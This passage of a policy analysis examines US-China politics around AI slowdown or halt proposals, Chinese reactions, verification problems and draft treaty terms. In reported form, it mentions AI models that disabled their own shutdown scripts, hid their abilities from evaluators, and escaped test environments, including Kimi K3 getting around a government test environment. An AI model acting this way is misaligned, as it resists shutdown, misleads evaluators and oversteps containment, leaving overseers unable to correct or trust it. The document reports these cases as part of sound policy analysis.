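Dodge and Hochberg recommend denying China chips, software and expertise instead of agreeing a treaty, while the United States moves as fast as it can. Yet they describe existing controls as leaky. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Their approach is still partly favoured over a halt, because leaky controls slow a rival down, while a halt that only one side obeys could reverse the lead. But their approach does nothing about a dangerous American model, and faster development would probably bring one sooner.

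Dodge and Hochberg's proposal and Anthropic's both begin by denying China chips. Anthropic wants the resulting lead partly so that the United States and China can cooperate on safety, while Dodge and Hochberg want it because they consider cooperation hopeless. Beijing could not tell from a new export rule which plan Washington was following.

Other American think tanks want to test whether cooperation is possible. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to use their September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them. This work would help even a government that had not decided whether to slow down, because neither country could safely agree to a halt without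 it.

### What officials did while they were rejecting limits

The administration's actions in 2026 did not always match its public dismissal of AI safety rules. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that Trump said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". But in June his Commerce Department had already issued the order that led Anthropic to shut down its two strongest models for several weeks. Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it showed similar capabilities.

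Washington had already restricted access to finished models because of what they could do, but it had not stopped anyone from training new ones. The order to Anthropic was also directed at foreign users. These restrictions show that American officials take some dangerous capabilities seriously, but not that they would accept a limit on American training in exchange for a Chinese one.

By the end of September, Trump had signed the voluntary White House accord with AI companies. On 3 October, Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but granted that greater cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). He also said that AI companies must take responsibility for the risks they create, and that the United States would propose an incident warning system with China (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions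 is not leadership*, 2026). A warning system requires far less trust than a halt trigger, because each country can warn the other about an accident without giving up any of its own work.

### Critics who see commercial self-protection

Trump and his allies dismissed the calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Some people who want stronger regulation also criticized the calls as self-serving.

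Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and speaking of a potential $30 trillion market, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. For example, the plan would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

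Karpf sees the evaluators inside companies as a particular weakness. If they were paid as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would come from people with a large stake in the company, and if they were paid a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors can do similar work only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Beijing would have even more reason to doubt such evaluators if it had to rely on them to learn that an American model had met a trigger or that an American laboratory had stopped.

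Anthropic's forecasts have also attracted suspicion. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 when he made a similar argument in January 2025, and asks why the date is now 2028. A deadline that always stays two years away would be a convenient reason for urgent chip controls, but the date is uncertain, and moving it by a year or so may simply reflect learning from events.

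The response of Anthropic's competitors counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the plan only protects Anthropic from them. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the essay by the evening it appeared, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all sides, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Companies trying to overtake Anthropic would have little reason to support such a plan. They could still gain together from rules that burden smaller companies and Chinese open models. An official in Beijing would care more about that possibility than about which American company came first.

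### What public statements can reveal about motive

People can make the same proposal in the same words out of sincerity or self-interest. Karpf thinks nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, because people who trust him will see responsible leadership and people who don't will see a sales pitch. The experiments on peace proposals found a similar reaction to offers from a distrusted side, but here Americans are judging another American.

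In January, Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He took this hard line months before he proposed a slowdown in September, so he did not invent it to win over hawks, though he may have emphasised it for that purpose. His earlier support for chip export controls also makes it hard for him to persuade Beijing that they exist only to make a slowdown possible.

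Actions that disadvantage the speaker are better evidence of intent than statements. By November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators in its offices, although no law required it to. This exposes some of its secrets and mistakes, which supports the view that Amodei means what he writes about safety. The arrangement is weak evidence of his intentions toward China, because access for American evaluators does not reduce the American lead or give Beijing a way to check Anthropic's work.

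Trump's attacks on a slowdown came shortly before Xi's visit in September. He may have been stating a settled view, taking an opening position for the talks or appealing to supporters who want to beat China. His willingness to sign a voluntary accord that same month suggests that he was less opposed to limits than he sounded.

Public statements are a guide to what officials will find hard to concede. In a June speech, Bessent described himself as one of the main people responsible for American AI policy and argued that the United States must stay ahead because its lead is what makes China willing to talk. Whatever his reasons for saying so, Beijing can expect him to resist a halt that stopped American companies while Chinese companies caught up.

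## Chinese statements and what Beijing then agreed to

The Chinese government criticised Amodei's call for a slowdown on 14 September 2026, two days after he published it. Less than a week later, Chinese negotiators were discussing AI with American officials. Most Chinese critics attacked the people proposing the slowdown or the advantage those people hoped to keep, and very few disputed the danger.

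### The Foreign Ministry's reply

At a regular press conference, a reporter asked the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about the call by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for companies to slow down, and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, published Guo's answer. He said that AI concerns the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should work to make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He added that "spreading various threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, which was in nobody's interest.

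Guo did not say whether China would slow down. The answer fits the second half of the question better than the first, since "threat narratives" most naturally means claims that China is a threat. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, uses "fear-mongering" instead in its English version of the answer. That sounds more like a dismissal of warnings about AI itself, and foreign readers could easily conclude that Beijing had denied the danger.

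Chinese state media also disagreed about what Guo was answering. The broadcaster CCTV described the question as one about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat, and left out the slowdown. Two days later, Qi presented the same answer in Global Times as a response to the "slow down" narrative. The full exchange supports CCTV's reading better, although Guo could have welcomed a slowdown and did not.

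### The experts in Global Times

Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry analyst, expressed the suspicion most directly, telling Qi that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". Ma thought the rapid improvement of Chinese models had made American companies nervous. He also predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted only the others to do it.

Inspections could address the fear that American companies would keep running, but not the complaint that a halt would keep the United States ahead, because a joint halt that everyone obeyed would preserve the American lead more reliably than one that people broke.

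Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, objected to the terms more than the motives. He told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold other countries back. Anthropic had stated such an aim in May, when it wrote that it hoped to "lock in" the American lead. Xin also complained that Washington's concern with containing China was pushing safety aside, which suggests he thought the risks were real.

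Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for American companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

Qi's article argues that the executives who wanted a slowdown and the officials who refused one were both trying to contain China. If supporting a slowdown and refusing one are both hostile, no American answer could be sincere, and the argument does not indicate which terms China might accept.

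None of these four experts is an AI researcher, and Global Times chose both the people and the quotations. Their remarks are good evidence of how the party press wanted readers to understand the slowdown, but not of what Chinese AI scientists think or what officials would say in a closed meeting.

### Fudan's analysis of the June proposal

Five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre had already examined an earlier Anthropic proposal at much greater length in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They were responding to a 4 June report in which Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement. They say, fairly, that Anthropic wanted a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify it. In the sentence they quote, Anthropic asks for "the option to slow or temporarily pause", which is less than the paper's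 title suggests.

The researchers' commercial objections concern timing. Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public on 1 June, a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. It published its warning on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. The figures it used to show danger, such as the share of its code that Claude wrote, also advertised its product. The researchers add that Amodei did not sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

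This shows that the warning was convenient for Anthropic, but it could still be true. Fudan's researchers also treat Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department as brand-building, but that commercial explanation fits badly with how much the company said it would lose. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department remove its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

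The technical objections would apply whoever proposed a halt:

- Companies can train models secretly in private data centres and can announce a slowdown while continuing internally. No independent body exists to check them.
- Developers update frontier models within weeks or months, so the technology would pass through several generations while governments negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would remain outside any agreement among the leading companies.

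The last of these is the weakest objection to a trigger set near the frontier, because few of those groups have enough compute to reach the trigger. The objection would become stronger during a long halt as better methods reduced the compute required.

The first geopolitical objection is that no state will willingly limit a technology it considers vital to its security. The researchers also cite press reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the company had sent six engineers to help the agency use it and design offensive cyber operations. They add that Anthropic's two bans mainly protect Americans. A Chinese official would have good reason to be wary of safety advice from a company that was helping to plan cyberattacks, possibly against China.

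The researchers say little about the American lead over China. They argue that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and would extend Anthropic's advantage, but this is a complaint about one company's position. They take much of their case against Anthropic from Western critics, including Altman, who had called the company's approach "fear-based marketing", and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser.

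### How much of the suspicion comes from unequal positions

Qi also objected to the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation in Amodei's plan. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, makes the same complaint in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a technical document unrelated to Amodei. It lists export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks to AI because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and services. An American negotiator would regard these controls as a separate subject from safety.

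On 30 August, before Amodei's essay, a social media account linked to CCTV wrote that the United States must prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks (Bloomberg, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, 2026). This demand for equal duties is easier to meet than a demand for an equal position.

| Target of the objection | Who raised it | What might answer it |
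|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | Fudan's researchers, quoting Western critics | Better evidence of danger |
| The proposer's motives | Foreign Ministry, Ma, Li, Zhou, Fudan's researchers | A different proposer, or a costly concession |
| Unequal terms | Ma, Xin, the CCTV-linked account | Equal duties, compensation or a favourable restart |
| Export controls | Qi, TC260 | Looser controls |
| Enforcement | Ma, Fudan's researchers | Inspections |

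Objections to the proposer are the most common in this small collection. This resembles reactive devaluation, but the count is weak evidence because editors selected most of the objections.

Suspicion of a proposed slowdown depends partly on the proposer's position, since nobody could accuse a company in tenth place of trying to preserve its lead. Complaints about export controls are also about inequality. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that some analysts already regard the controls as a form of pacing imposed on China alone. On that view, a joint halt would be a second restriction, and Beijing would expect Washington to discuss both.

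So asymmetry probably explains more of the suspicion than the few direct complaints about terms suggest, but not all of it. The objections about share sales and spying, and the difficulty of verification, would remain even if neither country were ahead.

### Chinese warnings about the same danger

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on the day Guo spoke. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week. The date was therefore probably a coincidence rather than a reply to Amodei.

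Official concern grew across the framework's three editions. In 2024, the committee wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that copied itself, gathered resources and sought power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

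In the preface to the 2026 edition, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating tendency, with models optimising themselves and improving recursively (自我递归提升). It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Anthropic described the same danger in June, as did Amodei in September.

The committee also describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of test environments to attack real systems. It does not name the models or their developers. The framework calls for research on "consensus rules" for catastrophic AI risks, and for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A halt trigger would need all of these. But TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority, and none of its five governing principles specifies a capability at which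 training must stop.

Senior officials have made similar statements. Xi said at a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should always remain under human control. His speech was about building a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026). In May, Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents that require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. These guidelines are better evidence of real concern than a speech, because Chinese companies have to bear the cost and the United States gives nothing in return.

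On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. This fear is different from the fear that people will lose control of AI. A halt on training would do little about Chen's concern, because the United States would keep Mythos. It might make the concern worse by stopping China from building an equally capable model to defend itself.

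Chinese policymakers tend to regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That belief would make racing more attractive to them. The researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted by The News International, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume. The two seem to agree on what could go wrong, but it is much less clear whether they agree on how likely it is.

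Some Chinese scholars have proposed limits of their own. In an interview in March, Jiang Tianjiao of the same Fudan centre called for international red lines on military AI and better communication between the great powers (Yang, 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*). He argued that language models were too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons. A red line of this kind would limit how armed forces use a model but leave each country free to train a better one.

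Diao Daming of Renmin University in Beijing came closer to the American debate. After the September summit, he said on state radio that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to manage the "pace and direction" (节奏和方向) of AI development, 央视新闻 reported. He was explaining an agreement the government had just made, and he did not propose slowing down. Still, state media broadcast the idea that the two powers should manage the pace together less than two weeks after Guo's reply.

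### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After their Beijing summit in May, the two governments agreed to set up an official AI dialogue, according to Sheehan. The first discussion took place only in September, shortly before Xi travelled to Washington, as part of the trade negotiations. Bessent used those meetings to press for an incident channel, according to Berkowitz.

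The CCTV-linked account had demanded proof of equal rules before any substantive talks. Three weeks later Beijing was in talks, although no one had announced that Washington had met the condition. Either the condition was a bargaining position or Beijing did not consider these talks substantive.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths "instead of guarding against each other" (而不是相互设防), according to Xinhua. He supported continuing the dialogue and keeping humans in control of AI. Trump replied, also according to Xinhua, that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more.

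China then published eight points of agreement, listed by CCTV News (央视新闻). The seventh covers the channel for incidents and the AI dialogue, which has another round due in November. According to Xinhua's English-language *Urgent* (2026), the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, which commits neither government to do anything afterwards. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) described the Chinese statement as giving few details. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

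The first of the eight points is a promise to build relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Diao explained reciprocity as a balance of rights and duties, in which one side cannot keep all the rights while the other carries all the duties. Both governments could use that principle in an argument over a joint halt. Washington could point out that both sides would have an equal duty to stop, while Beijing could point out that the models each side kept would be unequal.

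The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of that meeting differ more. In Xinhua's version, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xinhua's account does not mention military AI, the "minimum guardrails" that BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), or the round of dialogue due that month.

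Beijing may have accepted the military principle privately and chosen not to publish it, or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more specific. The Chinese summary of the summit and Bessent's television interview are both selective political accounts, so an omission from one doesn't disprove the other. But each government can hold the other only to what both have acknowledged, and for November that is very little. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

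The two governments have still not settled what to call AI. The White House announced in September that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". In November, Xinhua used the Chinese term for superintelligence (超级智能) in reporting Trump's words and the ordinary term for AI (人工智能) in reporting Xi's. A treaty limiting "superintelligence" would need a definition that both governments accepted.

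### Whether suspicion blocked an agreement

The two governments kept talking despite suspicion, even when Washington tightened the controls that Chinese critics resented most. The American rule on Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety.

The United States and China each gave up little in what they agreed to. An exchange of views takes no chips or models from either country. An incident channel could expose an embarrassing failure, but each government can presumably decide which incidents to report. If both armies already intend to keep humans involved in major strikes, a promise to do so changes nothing, and no one has described a way to check it. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the military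 understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why the two governments could reach it.

Suspicion may have pushed the negotiations away from limits on training and towards these easier subjects. The public record is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it. No published account mentions either government offering the other a halt trigger in 2026, so as far as is publicly known, Beijing had none to refuse. Amodei's proposal came from a company, his own president rejected it, and it was for pacing rather than a halt. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi asked for cooperation. The leading power was at least as reluctant as the trailing one, although Xi's request was too vague to commit him to anything.

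A simpler explanation is that governments usually begin with easy subjects, whether or not they suspect each other. Sheehan had recommended modest exchanges in July because he thought binding agreements were probably impossible for now. He also warned American officials to walk away if China offered more safety work in return for looser chip controls. The eight points from September contain no such trade, so China has no compensation for a future halt, but it also has not yet traded its cooperation on safety for concessions.

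### Whether Beijing's position could change

In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes that Beijing's response to Amodei stemmed from geopolitics, particularly fierce opposition to American containment. He thinks Beijing's position may well change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

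Several events support Singer's view. Guo never ruled out a slowdown. The Chinese government agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel within two weeks, and DeepSeek announced in December that it would test its models for loss of control before publishing their weights. Chinese companies are also starting to see the kind of evidence Singer has in mind. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times.

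But a position that comes from geopolitics may not be temporary. The rivalry has lasted for years, and the November chip rule gave Beijing a new grievance. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia told The Guardian, in remarks summarised by The News International, that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su considers AI a matter of sovereignty for Beijing, which has spent years narrowing the gap. Frightening test results would not remove that motive. Beijing might respond with stricter rules for its own companies, as it has already done for AI agents, but still refuse a joint halt that kept them behind.

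China's position could also change as it did on nuclear test bans, which it accepted only once it had a nuclear force it considered adequate. If AI follows that pattern, Beijing will become more willing to stop as its models approach the American ones, regardless of its safety test results. If Singer is right, a serious accident with a Chinese model could make Beijing willing to stop while it is still behind. An accident with an American model would be a less certain test of Singer's view, because Chinese officials could treat it as another reason to distrust American companies.

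## Draft terms meant to even out the cost

Neither government has published terms for a halt trigger, but researchers and think tanks have drafted terms for related agreements. Some are meant to reduce the trailing power's losses, and others to protect the leading power. Such terms could make a difference in China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) describes the mood in Chinese technology and policy circles as scepticism rather than rejection, despite official criticism.

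### A treaty that stops both countries on the first day

Scher and colleagues drafted terms for a joint halt without a trigger. Their ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would apply to every member at once, whoever was ahead. They decided against waiting for a dangerous capability to appear because nobody can reliably predict when one will. They also point out that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Under a halt trigger, that extra burden would fall on the leader, the only country with such a model.

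Companies could keep using their existing models but could train them further with no more than 10^23 FLOP. New runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an agreed list. The draft would also stop research into better training methods, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, after about 15 months a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1, which used four times as much compute. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would shorten this to about seven months. The research ban would keep China behind the halted American models, which it could otherwise gradually catch up with while obeying the compute limit.

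Scher and colleagues nevertheless admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would still have the best models when the agreement took effect, so the United States would mainly lose the chance to extend its lead. It could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train better models, and inspectors might learn some of its secrets.

Under the draft, China would have more influence than it has now. The United States and China would be the first two members of the agreement's governing council, and each could verify compliance itself. This partly answers the complaint that Washington writes rules for others. Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment would apply mainly to countries outside the agreement, so China would help enforce them instead of being their main target.

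Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. That threshold is about a 47th of the total processing performance above which the November export rule requires a licence. The United States would have to open many more sites to inspection, since it has about nine times as much compute. Scher and colleagues would not rely on voluntary declarations, because they expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

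This draft protects both countries from a rival that openly keeps training, but it compensates neither for halting. China would remain behind in AI models, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its best chance of pulling further ahead.

### Who decides when training resumes

The conditions for ending that halt are open to argument. Scher and colleagues suggest they might include a research field with years of success in making AI safe, an established consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A government that benefits from the halt could always say the consensus was not yet strong enough.

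Finke examined eight earlier treaties, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none includes a goal that would end the treaty once met. They mostly cover how a country can leave early. For an agreement on AI, he assumes a compute cap signed by China and the NATO countries, with the United States about seven months ahead. He then grades possible conditions for relaxing the cap on accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the real danger, and sovereignty, meaning how free it leaves each government to change its mind.

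| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

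The grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show a problem for the trailing power. The most accurate condition, progress in safety, is also easy for a government to dispute for its own advantage. Finke warns that someone who wanted to prolong the limits could deliberately cause AI incidents, and that a country whose participation in a global project was required could delay it. A fixed date is a poor measure of the danger, but neither side can postpone it alone.

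Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap in steps. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. China could therefore refuse an extension that kept it behind, and the United States could refuse one if it thought China was evading the agreement.

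But five years may be too long for the agreement to survive. In Gan's example, restraint holds until about month 19, because growing stocks of chips let a cheater move faster. If both countries can prove that they are doing matching amounts of safety research, it holds until about month 25. Gan compares these dates with Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that also has a five-year pause. In that scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Freezing the number of chips as well would make restraint last longer, but it would also preserve the American advantage in hardware.

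A right to leave early helps the two countries unequally. Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. If China gave notice while eight months behind, American companies could prepare to resume on the same day as Chinese companies and keep their whole lead. If the United States gave notice, Chinese companies could spend the four months building data centres but could not use them to catch up. Finke included the clause mainly in case a country outside the agreement started to catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

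### Letting the follower close part of the gap

An agreement could fall between a joint halt and a separate halt. In the running example, both countries gain 2 points a month, and the follower is at 94 when the leader reaches the trigger of 110 in month 5. The agreement could stop the leader there and let the follower continue to a chosen level between 94 and 110.

| Part of the gap the follower may close | Follower stops at | Follower stops in | Gap when training resumes | Time to close it at the old speed |
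|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (joint halt) | 94 | Month 5 | 16 points | 8 months |
| Half | 102 | Month 9 | 8 points | 4 months |
| All (separate halt) | 110 | Month 13 | None | None |

The leader stops at 110 points in every row, so each month of permitted catch-up reduces its lead but not its points. In the middle row, the follower is 8 points below where it would have been without a halt by month 13, half its shortfall under a joint halt.

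A government that cared only about its own capability and the shared danger would have little reason to refuse the middle row, but one that cared about relative gains would have reason to. Even so, bargaining over how much of the gap to close should be easier than choosing between two incompatible rules, because each side can make a small concession.

The terms in the middle row are harder to inspect than a complete stop. Chinese laboratories would still be training models, and inspectors would have to make sure that none went past 102 points. A laboratory could hide an illegal run more easily among legal ones than in a data centre where all training had stopped. But American researchers would already have studied models between 94 and 102 points and could warn Chinese developers about dangerous behaviour they had found.

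### Sharing models instead of letting the follower train

The leader could also give the follower a model. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* by Goldstein and Salib points out that two countries can use the same model at once and that copying it costs almost nothing. A leader in AI, unlike a leader in battleships, can therefore let its rival catch up instantly.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the United States will use it to get far ahead, and threatens war. The two governments make a mostly one-sided deal, under which China checks that American development is moving slowly. In return for accepting that the United States will stay ahead for now, China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of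 the economic gains.

This is close to a separate halt with inspectors in only one country. In the scenario, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, so there is less to monitor in China. American politicians would probably see it as giving in to a threat and then conceding even more, although the alternative in the scenario is a possible nuclear war.

In the running example, the leader had a 102-point model in month 1. If it gave the follower that model when the halt began in month 5, the follower would close half the gap in the AI it could use, without training anything. But its engineers would still have built nothing better than a 94-point model, so it would remain well behind in the ability to make new models.

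The two governments would probably disagree about what "giving" meant. The United States would prefer to offer access through American servers, so that it could cut China off if China cheated. China saw in June how quickly an American order could shut down a model, so it would want the weights. But once China had them, the United States could not take them back or make sure every copy stayed secure.

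### A jointly owned laboratory

Goldstein and Salib proposed a more ambitious kind of sharing in April 2025. The United States and China would merge two of their best laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment to the merged laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the compute for running the models roughly equally, because a country with the best model but very few chips would gain little from it.

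Such a laboratory would continue to train better models, so it is not a halt, though Goldstein and Salib expect it to be more careful without a rival close behind. It could become part of a halt if the two countries banned everyone else from training beyond the trigger. Scher and colleagues also suggest a globally monitored project as one of the conditions for ending their halt.

The United States would bear most of the burden. If it had 9 units of compute for running models and China had 1, an equal division would leave each with 5, so the United States would give up 44 percent of its supply. It would also share methods that its companies spent billions of dollars developing. Other American companies might have to accept permanent second place behind a laboratory that was half Chinese.

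In return, neither country could fall behind as long as the joint laboratory was the best in the world. Goldstein and Salib need this condition because either government might otherwise develop a better model in secret and share an inferior one. The condition is difficult to guarantee because the government that believes it can win alone has the strongest reason to keep its best researchers out of the joint laboratory. At present, that government is more likely to be Washington.

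A joint laboratory is more attractive to American officials when their country's lead is narrow. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) had argued a month earlier that recent Chinese progress made collaboration the rational American response. By the same logic, if chip controls widen the gap, American officials will see less need for the laboratory, while Chinese officials will want it more.

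### Chips as a threat and as a reward

In October 2026 the same two researchers, Salib and Simon Goldstein, relied more on pressure, recommending that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual pacing deal. Throttling here presumably means holding back Chinese AI, most obviously by restricting China's supply of chips. They accept that China will refuse permanent second place, so the threat is meant to make having no deal worse, not to replace a fair deal.

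Washington has the means to make such a threat. IFP estimates that American and allied controls on chip-making equipment give the United States a 50-to-100-fold advantage in producing AI compute. Its advantage in compute that companies can use is only about tenfold, because Chinese companies also buy licensed American chips, obtain smuggled ones, use foreign factories and rent processors abroad. Much of China's supply therefore depends on American decisions. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 processors in Thailand, according to the White House.

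A threat to restrict chips is useful only while Washington can still decide not to carry it out. The November rule has already restricted rental abroad, so an American negotiator could now offer to relax it as well as threaten to tighten it. Chinese officials might find the offer insulting because they regard the controls as unfair. Still, a restriction that Washington would trade for mutual restraint is better for them than one it intends to keep regardless. If the deal only restored China's old speed, though, China would remain about as far behind as before, and it would need some form of catch-up to escape second place.

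IFP wants the United States to extend its lead before making any such bargain. It puts the lead at about eight months and thinks tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 to one. Better defences against distillation could add about seven months, by an American industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States time to manage dangerous AI research, leverage in talks, and room to move compute from developing new models to making them safer.

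A longer lead would also make an agreement harder to balance. At 2 points a month, a two-year lead is 48 points. Even if the parties let China close only half of that gap, China would have to train for a year while American companies made no progress. IFP also wants policies that avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious countries, and such policies would protect a leader that slowed down. Beijing would get little from the plan except a dialogue and the prospect of better ways to check American compliance.

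The opposite approach is to give China chips in return for restraint. Suppose both countries halt in month 5, with the United States at 110 points and China at 94. Once training resumes, the United States still advances 2 points a month, while China has received enough chips to advance 3. China would catch up 16 months after the restart. The United States would keep its whole lead during the halt and part of it for more than a year afterwards, and China would have a realistic way out of second place.

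The extra chips would also make cheating faster. China would need eight months of secret training to reach 110 at 2 points a month, but a little over five at 3 points, so American inspectors would have about a third less time to notice. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, but an agreement needs about seven, so it would fail from the first day.

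The United States could reduce this risk by delivering the chips gradually, or by keeping them in monitored data centres until training resumed. China would then have to trust that the later deliveries would arrive, and it has reason to doubt this because American policy on chip sales has changed several times. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls, and calls a middle path more likely. Trading chips for restraint would fit the transactional approach. Under the middle path, Beijing could not be sure that a promised delivery would still arrive after the next dispute.

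### Early warnings and the country that sets them off

Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering, wants governments to negotiate when to brake instead of how fast to move. She does not expect perfect verification, but she wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that each government has a selfish reason to comply. She describes indicators showing that "we are approaching" a dangerous capability, a description that best fits a joint halt.

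The choice of indicators affects which country causes that halt. The United States would probably be the first to reach a limit on the share of AI research done by AI, since its models are better at the long programming tasks such research requires. It would even more clearly be the first to reach a limit on total compute. But Wagman also suggests watching for unusual increases in compute. By that measure, a Chinese company that suddenly doubled a small stock of chips could look more alarming than an American one that steadily enlarged a huge stock.

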